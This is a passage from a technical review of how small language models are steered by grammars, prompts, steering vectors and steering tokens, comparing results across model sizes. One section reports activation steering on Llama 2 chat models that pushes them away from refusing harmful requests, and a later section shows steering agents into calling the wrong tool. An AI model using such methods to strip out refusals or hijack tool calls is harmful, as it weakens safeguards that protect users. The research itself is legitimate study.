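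Training can replace some of this searching when an app always uses the same grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains models by rewarding good output under a grammar, without example answers. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised a single constrained draft's score by an average of 9.8 points. On two of the tasks, the single draft did at least as well as search methods that generated ten times as much text. The method isn't zero-shot, but the result suggests that a model without this training loses a fair amount of quality when a grammar restricts it.

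### Letting a large model write the control program

Users often can't program a check for a property they can describe. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents DisCIPL, a system in which a large model, GPT-4o, writes a short program from the user's request. The program then controls the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B.

One task is to write a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the 4th, 8th and 11th are "Glasgow", "in" and "and". The program counts the words, and the 1B model chooses most of them. The program has the model write three words, inserts "Glasgow", and lowers the draft's weight if the model gave that word a low probability. It soon drops a draft that begins "The year begins Glasgow" but keeps one that begins "The students at Glasgow".

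Grand and colleagues tested this on sentences and paragraphs with strict rules, and on four puzzles, such as writing a poem of eight lines with eight words each. The program ran 32 drafts for a sentence, 8 for a paragraph and 16 for a puzzle. The table shows the share of outputs that met every rule, with a coherence score out of 10 from GPT-4o-mini in brackets:

| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
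|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4% (9.0) | 60% (7.8) | 8% (8.7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B with GPT-4o's program | 81% (5.7) | 88% (7.5) | 42% (6.4) |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% (9.1) | 87% (9.3) | 25% (9.4) |
| o1 alone | 95% (7.7) | 99% (8.8) | 82% (9.0) |

On sentences, the 1B model with a program did far better than GPT-4o did by itself, and came fairly close to o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Writing complete drafts and checking them afterwards succeeded only 11% of the time. However, the program made the sentences much less coherent, and they could have the right words in the right places but still make little sense.

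The results also varied a lot between requests. The combined system succeeded in 50% of attempts to list ingredients for a brownie recipe within an $18 budget, with the program keeping track of the prices, while GPT-4o never succeeded. But when the task was to write a grant abstract without certain words, GPT-4o succeeded in 98% of attempts and the combined system in 20%.

Many failures came from the programs GPT-4o wrote, not from the small model. One program produced a sentence of exactly 102 characters, as requested, and then added a punctuation mark. On the puzzles, 18% of runs still ended in an error after three attempts. When Grand and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to an expert's program for the same task, the success rate on puzzles rose from 42% to 70% with the same 1B model.

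The 1B model's output has the requested property, without any training for it. But GPT-4o interprets the request, which is the hardest part for small models, so these scores don't show that the 1B model is reliable on its own.

I would count this as steering a small model if the large model only has to help during setup. For example, if a company wants every reply to contain a question and stay below 60 words, a large model can write that program once, and the phone can then use it offline for every customer. In the experiments, however, GPT-4o wrote a new program for each request. A phone that worked this way would have to connect to a large model and send it every request, which removes two of the main reasons for using a small one.

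### When a plain instruction works better

Adjusting word probabilities may be unnecessary if a model does what the prompt asks. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared prompting with four older control methods and found that prompting usually outperformed them on instruction-tuned models. The paper also introduced ConGenBench, a collection of 17 datasets for such tests.

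Two of the older methods were FUDGE and NeuroLogic. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict whether a half-written text will end up with the property, then favors tokens that raise this prediction. NeuroLogic writes out a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores the result. Crowd workers rated the texts from 1 to 10. These are the ratings for Mistral, a 7B model:

| Model and method | Not toxic | Positive |
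|---|---|---|
| Base model, no control | 6.48 | 7.26 |
| Base model, FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| Base model, NeuroLogic | 7.42 | 7.57 |
| Instruction-tuned model, FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 |
| Instruction-tuned model, NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 |
| Instruction-tuned model, zero-shot prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 |
| Texts by the paper's first author | 7.92 | 8.04 |

The older methods clearly helped the base model, but a one-line instruction to the tuned model did better and matched the human texts. On the tuned model, the methods differ by only about the typical standard deviation the paper reports. Still, there is little reason to train a classifier for a property that a simple request produces at least as well.

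This objection is strong for tone and sentiment but weaker for exact form. Prompting left much more room for improvement on requests for exactly five words or exactly one noun, which people find easy. The comparison omitted classifier-free guidance, grammars and sequential Monte Carlo. A 7B model is also above the range of small models, so the result may not hold for a 1B model that responds more weakly to instructions.

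Large models used to have trouble with exact form too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that large models struggled with detailed hard constraints and sometimes did worse than smaller models fine-tuned for the task. A small model's failure to count words was therefore weak evidence that it needed more parameters.

Reasoning has since improved results on these tasks more than size has. In the tests by Grand and colleagues, GPT-4o failed most of the sentence tasks when it answered directly, and did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded 35% of the time. OpenAI's o1 reached 95% by reasoning first, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A 1B model with a control program beat GPT-4o at such tasks, but it no longer beats the best large models. Its remaining advantages are that it can run on the user's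 own device and that it makes violations impossible, rather than rare, for rules a grammar can express.

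## Whether prompting gains more from size than steering vectors do

A steering vector should bring small models close to large ones if small models are bad only at following written requests, but changing the method won't help much if they are worse at expressing a property however one asks for it. To find out which is true, researchers need to run both methods on models of different sizes and score the replies in the same way.

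The results for format instructions already suggested that prompting gains more from size. Gemma 2 9B followed written instructions much more often than the 2B model did, while a steering vector alone worked no better in the larger model. But formats like JSON are a narrow kind of property, and most requests are about content or tone.

### A test with 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a much wider range of properties. It tested vectors at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, with a list of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer. The model had to answer an ordinary request while working one of the concepts into its reply.

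For prompting, another language model wrote a steering prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the request. For the average-difference vectors, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies containing the concept, and the model being steered wrote 72 ordinary ones. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that worked best on five requests and tested it on five others.

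A judge model scores each reply in the way that Yang and colleagues also use, with grades from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, combined by their harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Since any 0 makes the whole score 0, a reply scores either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.7 therefore means that at least 30% of the replies scored 0, and an average of 0.3 means that at least 70% did.

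| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Prompting's score rose by about 0.35 from the 2B model to the 9B model, while the score of the average-difference vectors hardly changed. ReFT-r1, a vector trained to make replies that contain the concept more likely, came fairly close to prompting in the 2B model. It fell far behind in the 9B model, mostly because prompting improved so much.

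The two models had different concept lists, so the 9B model's concepts may have been easier. Each model also had a separate list for each layer tested. Prompting doesn't involve a layer, so the difference between its two scores for the same model shows how much the list matters. That difference is only 0.03 at 2B and 0.003 at 9B. Lists for different models could differ more in difficulty, but probably not enough to explain a gain of 0.35.

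The 2B model also seems to represent the concepts about as clearly as the 9B model. Given one text with the concept and one without, the average-difference vector ranked them correctly about 95% of the time in the 2B model and 92% to 96% of the time in the 9B model. This weakens the argument that small models can't be steered because they represent concepts poorly. But detecting a concept isn't enough to steer toward it, since a direction trained only for detection ranked the texts correctly about as often yet scored only about 0.1 when used for steering.

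### Vectors made from a description

Comparing prompts with vectors built from 144 examples isn't quite a zero-shot comparison. Wu and colleagues also trained a network on about 16,000 concepts to turn a written description into a vector, then tested it on concepts that weren't in its training data. Once the network is trained, a user needs only a description, as with prompting.

These vectors scored 0.415 in the 2B model and 0.466 in the 9B model, both at layer 20. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075 on the same lists. With only a description, then, prompting led by about 0.32 in the 2B model and 0.61 in the 9B model.

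They also tried converting a large model's vectors for use in a small one, which Stolfo and colleagues had left for future work. A vector converted from the 9B model scored 0.444 in the 2B model, compared with 0.509 for one trained directly on the 2B model, so the conversion didn't transfer the larger model's advantage.

### Better vectors, and models up to 27B

The flat scores could come from poor vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a better way to train them. It uses pairs of replies to the same request, one ordinary and one steered toward a concept. In one pair, the request is to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling. The ordinary reply is a plain list, while the steered reply compares one house to chips on a roulette table.

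Call the steered reply s and the ordinary one y. With the vector added to the hidden state, training tries to increase this difference:

Δ = β · log p(s | x) / (length of s) − log p(y | x) / (length of y)

Dividing by length keeps long replies from being penalized for having more tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the steered reply is unlikely under the unsteered model, so training puts more weight on such replies. A second part of the training removes the vector's direction from the hidden state and rewards the ordinary reply instead.

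These are the scores for prompting and for RePS vectors. All the models are instruction-tuned:

| Model and layer of the vector | Prompt | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 |

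At the better layer, the vector scored 0.06 higher than prompting in the 2B model. Repeated runs of the same setup differed by up to 0.05, so it is safer to call this a tie. In the 9B model, the vector scored 17% lower than prompting.

But these vectors did gain from size, with the score at the better layer rising from 0.756 to 0.892, though prompting gained almost three times as much. The flat results for average-difference vectors may therefore partly reflect how those vectors were made.

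The gap doesn't seem to keep widening. The vector scored 17% lower than prompting at 12B and 18% lower at 27B, about the same as at 9B. Between 12B and 27B, prompting gained 0.06 and the vector 0.04, which is little more than the variation between runs.

The jump from 9B to 12B isn't good evidence about size, because other things changed too. The larger models belong to a newer generation, and Wu and colleagues tested them on only 100 concepts. They also raised the reply limit for these models from 128 tokens to 768, and longer replies raised the scores of almost every model they tried.

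The vectors for the larger models also had better training data. For math concepts, the original AxBench data used math problems for training but general requests for testing, which puts trained vectors at a disadvantage but doesn't affect prompting. Wu and colleagues corrected this mismatch only for the 12B and 27B models, so the vectors in the 2B and 9B models might have scored higher with the corrected data.

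### Does this mean small models lose mainly in prompting?

For Gemma 2, the difference between 2B and 9B appears mostly in prompting, but no method made up for it in the 2B model. The 2B model's highest score with any method was 0.805, reached by training a change to the hidden state at four layers, while the prompted 9B model scored about 1.07. A developer who can only fit the 2B model on a phone might gain about 0.1 by training such a change for each concept, but would still be well behind the larger model.

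The prompting scores are also higher than an ordinary user should expect, because a stronger model wrote the prompts and some may have included examples. Yang and colleagues found that such help makes a difference even at 2B. A larger model may also make better use of a detailed prompt, especially one with examples, since larger GPT-3 models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. If so, part of the gain from 2B to 9B depends on well-written prompts.

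And all of these models belong to the Gemma family, so the flat vector scores may not hold in others.

### Asking for several things at once

Size might matter more when a reply has to meet several requirements. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as answering in German, in 70 to 90 words, with every word capitalized. A program checked whether each reply met all of them.

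The researchers compared written instructions with steering tokens. A steering token is a learned vector that the model receives as if it were an extra word at the end of the request. To learn one for "answer in Spanish", they run the model once with the written instruction and once with the token instead. They adjust the token until the model's next-token probabilities are about the same in both cases. The model's weights stay fixed.

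They then train one more token, which works like the word "and", on pairs of requirements. The test was whether it could also join three requirements, including some that they had left out of its training. These are the percentages of replies that met all three:

| Instruction-tuned model | Written instructions | Steering tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
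| Qwen3 14B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |

Written instructions gained 9.3 points from 8B to 14B, and steering tokens gained 8.5. In the Llama models, instructions gained 6.4 points from 3B to 8B, and steering tokens gained 5.6. Both methods therefore benefited about equally from size, unlike prompts and steering vectors in Gemma 2.

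One explanation is that a steering token works much like a written instruction. It enters through the input, so every layer processes it, and it is trained to reproduce the same model's behavior when following the written instruction. If the 4B model can't combine German with an exact length when asked in words, there is little better behavior for its tokens to learn. Only the later layers process a vector added at a middle layer, which may be why it depends less on the model's ability to follow instructions.

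Radevski and colleagues found that ordinary steering vectors in Qwen3 8B met two requirements at once in less than 2% of replies and often produced broken text. They didn't test these vectors at other model sizes.

The effect of size is also uneven. The 4B Qwen3 model did better than the 8B with either method alone, although another table in the paper lists the 8B model's score with written instructions as 54.0% instead of 52.1%. With written instructions, the 4B Qwen3 model scored 15 points higher than the 8B Llama model, a larger difference than any between sizes within a family.

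Steering tokens are also far from zero-shot. The researchers prepared 50,000 training prompts for each requirement, with replies written by a 30B model. Once trained, the tokens bring a 4B model within a point of a 14B model given written instructions, which makes them useful for an app that always needs the same few properties.

### Prompts that work equally well at every size

Prompting doesn't always work better in larger models. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and asked whether the action was acceptable. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

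They repeated the questions with two framings, one telling the model that it was a staunch defender of individual rights and the other of government authority. The difference between the average ratings under the two framings measures how far a prompt can move the model's stated opinion. In English, this difference averaged 3.10 out of a possible 4 across the main models.

The effect looked similar at every size within the Gemma 3 (4B to 27B), Qwen3 (8B to 235B) and Mistral (12B to 123B) families. Even the 4B Gemma model was highly steerable. Samway and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of size, but their results don't show the large improvement that AxBench found between 2B and 9B.

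The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. A model that has to defend government authority can write a fairly ordinary argument, because the question is already about that subject. In AxBench, the model has to bring an unrelated concept into its answer and still answer the question. The opinion ratings also ignore whether the answer is fluent or well argued, so a small model could get the full effect with a worse answer. Finally, all the models tested in these families were larger than 2B.

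Model size also makes little difference to how well prompting keeps a concept out of a reply. Wu and colleagues told the Gemma models to avoid a concept, then gave them requests that another model had rewritten to invite that concept. They reversed the concept grade, so a reply without the concept got 2. Prompting scored 1.40 at 2B and about 1.44 at 9B. On the newer models, it scored 1.30 at 12B and 1.26 at 27B. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid a topic may therefore have less reason to choose a larger model than a company that wants every reply to include something unusual.

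### Adding examples for broad and narrow targets

How specific the target is can matter more than whether one uses prompting or steering vectors. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to write more redundantly. The next level specifies how, for example by immediately paraphrasing each statement. The narrowest is to include an exact marker, such as "(i.e.," in the reply.

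They tested instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on targets for language, personality and sentiment. The scoring resembles AxBench's, but the grades run from 0 to 4. Averaged over the three models and three kinds of target, the overall scores were:

| Method | Broad target | Specified manner | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
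| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Average-difference vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Vectors did about as well as a prompt without examples on broad targets, but average-difference vectors almost always failed to produce an exact marker. This matters for AxBench because its concept descriptions came from an automatic process that, Wu and colleagues note, often favors particular words over broader ideas. A test with more broad targets like "enthusiastic" or "independent" might have given vectors higher scores at both 2B and 9B. The gap between prompting and vectors, and perhaps its growth with size, could have been smaller.

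Each example in the prompt was a question with two answers, one that fit the target and one that didn't. Including three such examples raised the score by about 0.3 for broad targets and for a specified manner, and by about 0.2 for exact markers. More than half of the gain for exact markers came from Llama's language markers, whose score rose from 2.10 to 3.15. Without that case, the average gain for exact markers was about 0.1. For Gemma's sentiment markers, the examples lowered the score from 2.99 to 2.71.

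Xu and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 0 to 16. For the broader targets, the first few examples brought most of the improvement. For exact markers, extra examples usually helped less and sometimes did harm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may copy accidental details from the examples. An example can show what kind of enthusiasm the user means by "be more enthusiastic", but an instruction to write "hooray" is already specific enough without one.

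A user who wants a friendlier chatbot should therefore try putting a few examples in the prompt before building a steering vector, which needs examples anyway. The GPT-3 results suggest that this would help a 2B model less than these 7B to 9B models, but that is uncertain because the study didn't compare sizes within a family.

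## Whether steering vectors work better or worse in larger models

In the AxBench tests on Gemma 2, average-difference vectors worked about equally badly at 2B and 9B. Among researchers who tested a wider range of sizes, one group found that steering weakens as models grow, another researcher found that it gets stronger, and a third group found no clear trend. Their studies used different models, properties and measures. They also changed the hidden state by different amounts, which can create a false trend.

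### Weaker steering in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the instruction-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. They tested only refusal. Each item paired a harmful request, such as one for help stealing money, with one answer that refuses and one that complies. They computed an average-difference vector from such items, added it at each layer in turn, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. This gave them a peak effect for each model.

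They then fitted a curve, where x is the parameter count in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

These are the values it gives:

| Parameter count | Peak effect on the curve | Did they test this size? |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | No |
| 3B | 0.76 | No |
| 7B | 0.21 | Yes |
| 13B | 0.09 | Yes |
| 70B | 0.08 | Yes |

The curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only three models, so it could match almost any three points that fall and then level off. Its good fit is therefore not evidence of a law. Nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B, so this is in effect a comparison of two models.

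We can't use the curve to predict the effect in small models either. For every model below about 2.3B, a range that includes models small enough to fit on a phone, it predicts a change in probability of more than 1, which is impossible. The paper sometimes describes the effect as a percentage, but y is most likely a change in probability, because if it were in percentage points, even the 7B model would have changed by only a fifth of a point.

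Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. That is possible, but another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation. At all three sizes, steering the model away from refusing worked better than steering it toward refusing. They think training had already moved the chat models far toward refusal, leaving little room for more.

When researchers measure steering by the change in a probability, the result depends on where that probability started. Suppose a vector multiplies the odds of a refusal by 10. A model that refuses half the time would then refuse 91% of the time, a gain of 41 points. A model that already refuses 95% of the time would rise to 99.5%, a gain of less than 5 points. If the larger Llama models were more certain of their answers before steering, the same change in odds would look like a weaker effect.

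### Stronger steering in Pythia

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite trend in Pythia, a family of base models. The tests used prompts that a model completes with one word, such as "Japan is located in". Each concept had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The steering vector was the average difference between the two answers, and its effect was measured by how much it raised the probability of the target word.

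Billa mainly aimed to predict which vectors would work, using the logit lens. This technique takes the model's last matrix, which normally turns only the final hidden state into token scores, and applies it to the hidden state at an earlier layer. If the right answer is "Asia", the lens is correct at that layer when "Asia" gets the highest score. Billa calculated the share of prompts for which the lens was correct at each layer and used the highest share as the concept's score.

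For comparison, Billa trained a small network that can reshape the hidden state before the last matrix reads it. Together, the two measures give three cases:

| Can the trained network find the answer? | Can the logit lens find it? | Expected result of adding a vector |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method can work, because the model hasn't represented the concept yet |
| Yes | No | An average-difference vector fails, but a more complex method might work |
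| Yes | Yes | An average-difference vector works |

The middle case explains some steering failures. At layer 15 of the Gemma 2 2B base model, the trained network recovered the right answer for more than 70% of prompts on all five subjects tested, while the logit lens recovered it for none. People often steer at a middle layer by default, but a vector from London to Paris left the text unchanged at layer 13. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

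The lens can predict steering effects because the matrix it uses also turns the steering vector into word scores. If "Paris" gets a high score, adding the vector makes "Paris" more likely. If unrelated words get high scores instead, the vector has a different effect. Across 23 or 24 concepts, the lens score and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models from 1.5B to 8B. Many concepts had both a score and an effect near zero, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with a lens score above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in the 2B and 2.8B models.

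In the Pythia comparison, Billa counted a concept as steerable if its lens score exceeded 10%. The label is therefore a prediction, and the last column shows what happened when Billa added the vectors:

| Pythia base model | Concepts predicted to be steerable | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 1.1 points |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 3.8 points |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 2.2 points |
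| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 3.0 points |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 3.7 points |

Billa describes this as a roughly 3.4-fold increase in the effect, which is true of the first and last rows. But the 410M model already did as well as the 6.9B, and the effect does not rise overall if the 160M model is excluded.

The number of predicted successes grows steadily up to 2.8B parameters, but this may mostly reflect how many prompts the models can answer correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, the lens rarely found the right answer for prompts that the model got wrong. Larger models answer more prompts correctly, so the lens finds more right answers in them. This is a real advantage for larger models, but it doesn't come from responding better to steering.

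Steering effects varied far more between concepts than between model sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector for continents raised the target word's probability by about 20 points, while the vectors for "round or flat" and "ancient or modern" had almost no effect. The same concepts tended to work in different models. Lens scores from a 1.5B Qwen model predicted the steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as the larger model's own scores did, with a correlation of 0.85. A developer can therefore use a small model to identify which concepts are worth steering in a large one. The method suits properties that correspond to a single word, but it isn't obvious which word to look for with the lens when the property is something such as a formal tone.

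### Why equal pushes aren't equal

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B toward concepts such as Paris. They first kept the vectors at their original length, steered at a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target's first token. Under these conditions, steering became steadily more effective as the models grew, but they then showed that this trend was fragile.

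The trouble with this setup is that the length of a hidden state differs between models, and so does the length of the vector. A transformer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the effect of a push depends on how large it is compared with the hidden state. Suppose the push is at right angles to the hidden state:

| | Length of hidden state | Length of push | Push as a share of hidden state | Push after rescaling to length 1 |
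|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Model B, same push | 400 | 20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Model B, same share | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.20 |

The same push of 20 affects model A about four times as much as model B. Comparing them at that strength could make B seem harder to steer, although it would respond just as well to a push of 80. In the Qwen3 models, the original vectors were between 12% and 27% as long as the hidden state, with no regular relation to model size.

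Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore set the push to a fixed share c of the hidden state's length, where ‖h‖ means the length of h:

h' = h + c · ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

They also stopped choosing the layer and c by hand. For each model, they found the combination that worked best on three quarters of the 24 concepts and tested it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had tested every concept. In every model, steering worked best at a layer about 80% of the way through.

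Finally, they used a stricter test of success. Each concept had a partner, such as Tokyo for Paris. To pass, the Paris vector had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors of the same length had to do neither. The table shows the share of concepts that passed and the average effect, on a logarithmic scale:

| Qwen3 base model | Passed, fixed layer and strength | Passed, chosen layer and strength | Average effect, chosen settings |
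|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

When all the models are steered at the same layer and strength, steering seems to get worse as the models get larger, even though the added vector is a constant share of the hidden state. The 0.6B and 14B models differ by only one concept out of 24 when the settings are chosen for each model. The same family of models can appear to get more steerable with size, less steerable, or neither, depending on the setup.

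With chosen settings, the average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). Going from 0.6B to 14B takes about 4.5 doublings, so even the top of the interval would add only about 3.3, a moderate increase for an effect that already varies between 7 and 17. The researchers estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

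The interval understates the true uncertainty because it was computed by resampling the concepts, which leaves out chance differences between training runs. The effect also more than halves between the 1.7B and 4B models. When the researchers repeated the analysis with half as many test prompts per concept, the slope stayed the same but the interval widened to between −2.87 and +4.05.

It is also unclear which correction mattered. Comparing each concept with its partner was enough to make the trend statistically insignificant, even with the original vectors and a fixed layer. But the slope in that version was still +0.22, and its interval, from −0.02 to +0.62, barely includes zero, so a small rise may well remain even though the setup caused the large one.

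The other families in the audit don't show a consistent advantage for larger models either. Among instruction-tuned Llama models, the average effect was 11.0 at 1B, 13.1 at 3B, 11.0 at 8B and 4.5 at 70B. The 70B figure isn't fully comparable, because the researchers tried fewer layers and strengths on the largest models. Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 had effects of 21.0 at 9B and 22.9 at 27B. The difference between the two families was much larger than most differences within them.

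### Which earlier comparisons this affects

The Llama 2 decline is open to this objection. Ali and colleagues tried every layer, but they set each vector's length to the average length of such differences in that model, without adjusting it to the hidden state. The vector may therefore have been weaker relative to the hidden state in the 70B model. They list scaling up the vector as future work, so we don't know whether a stronger one would have closed the gap.

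Billa's steering effects have the same weakness, which could be one reason why they vary erratically between 160M and 1B. The lens scores avoid it because they are measured without steering the model. The most dependable part of the Pythia result is therefore the growing number of concepts the lens can read, but this doesn't measure steering.

Plain vectors work about as well in Gemma 2 2B as in 9B, both for format instructions and for AxBench's concepts. These results are more dependable because the researchers set the steering strength separately for each model, although AxBench covered only two layers per model.

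No unit makes steering strength exactly equal across models. Wu, Zhao and Chen note that a vector scaled to the same share of the hidden state may still have different effects in two models. It is fairer to tune the layer and strength separately for each model, which a developer would have to do anyway, and then compare the results on new requests. Comparisons made this way show little sign that small models are harder to steer with a vector.

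### Steering a model toward a tool

A model acting as an agent can call tools, such as a calendar or a weather service, by writing the tool's name and its inputs. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change which tool a model calls. They averaged the hidden states from two example requests for each tool and subtracted one tool's average from another's. They then added 0.7 times this difference at the last layer, just before the model wrote the tool's name. When they steered Gemma 3 4B toward the music player on the request "Translate hello to French", it called the player with "hello" as the song.

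The main test used all 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools. The researchers also tried lists of real tools from an airline and a retailer, with 30 trials per model. All the models are instruction-tuned, and the figures are the percentages of calls that named the target tool:

| Model | 15 invented tools | Airline tools | Retail tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45 | 57 | 23 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 60 | 37 |
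| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 77 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 70 | 77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78 | 60 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31 | 60 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 57 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 70 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 47 | 43 |

On the invented tools, success rises with model size in both families. Steering at the last layer can change only the first token, so it can't choose between the four tools whose names begin with "get". That limits success to 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%. On those 165 pairs, success rose from 57% at 0.6B to 99% at 14B for Qwen3, and from 40% at 1B to 99% at 27B for Gemma 3.

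The pattern is much less regular with the real tools. On the airline list, Gemma 3 did better at 1B than at 27B, and Qwen3 peaked at 4B. With only 30 trials, differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance, but a strong general effect of size should still be visible.

The rise on the invented tools also depends on the steering strength. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, which checked only the first token, Gemma 3 1B succeeded 45% of the time at a strength of 0.7, 85% at 1 and 100% at 2. Qwen3 0.6B succeeded 50%, 90% and 100% of the time at the same strengths. The models of 4B and above already reached 85% to 100% at 0.7. The fixed strength in the main test was therefore high enough for the larger models but too low for the smallest ones.

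Stronger steering doesn't always make small models reliable. With five tools and a check of the full tool name, Gemma 3 1B succeeded in 39 of 60 trials at a strength of 1, while the 4B model succeeded in all 60. Gemma 3 270M did no better than chance at any strength. It couldn't choose the right tool without steering either, so a vector had no working selection process to redirect.

### Raising the score of one word

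The vectors in the main test did little more than make the first token of the tool's name more likely. The researchers showed this on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B by removing the part of each vector that directly raises the scores of the tools' names. At the last layer, this reduced successful pairs from 120–148 to at most 2. Writing the first token for the model worked better than steering, with 137 to 165 successes out of 210.

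The rise with size in the main test therefore mostly reflects how easily steering at strength 0.7 makes one token the most likely. It is weak evidence about whether larger models represent the choice better. A developer who knows which word the model should write doesn't need a steering vector, because changing the token probabilities is simpler.

Things are different in the middle of the network, where the model is still working out which tool to use. There, removing the part that raises the names' scores left 92% to 100% of the successes intact. At a strength of 0.7, steering at a middle layer worked less often than at the last layer, but stronger pushes reversed this for the two 4B models:

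| Instruction-tuned model | Last layer, strength 0.7 | Middle layer, strength 0.7 | Middle layer, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 42% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 60% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 25% | 75% |

With a middle layer and a strength of 2, the 4B Gemma model did better than the 27B model did in the main test. The comparison is unfair because the 27B model might also improve with different settings, and the researchers chose the middle layer using the same requests they tested. Still, the result shows that changing a small model's settings can matter more than replacing it with a model almost seven times as large.

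### Base models and instruction-tuned models

One might expect instruction tuning to matter less for vectors than for prompts, because a vector doesn't ask the model to follow a request. In the tool experiments, it mattered a great deal. These are the success rates on the 15 invented tools at the last layer:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% |
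| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% |

The tuned 4B Gemma model did much better than the 12B base model and nearly as well as the 27B one. At 1B, the base model did no better than picking a tool at random. Increasing the steering strength helped base models less than tuned ones. In the first-token test, the 4B base model peaked at 80% and fell to 65% as the strength increased further, while the tuned version reached 100% and stayed there.

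Part of the reason is probably that many base models can't write tool calls at all. On a public set of requests, the Gemma 3 4B base model named the right tool 3% of the time and the tuned version 92%. Yet the base model's hidden state was closest to the right tool's average hidden state 75% of the time. This resembles Billa's middle case, where the information is there but doesn't reach the output. But a separate program that read only the request did slightly better, so the hidden state may have reflected the topic of the request rather than a choice of tool.

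The tuned models' vectors also point 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly toward the words they are meant to produce. That would make steering at the same strength more effective at the last layer, where success depends on raising a word's score.

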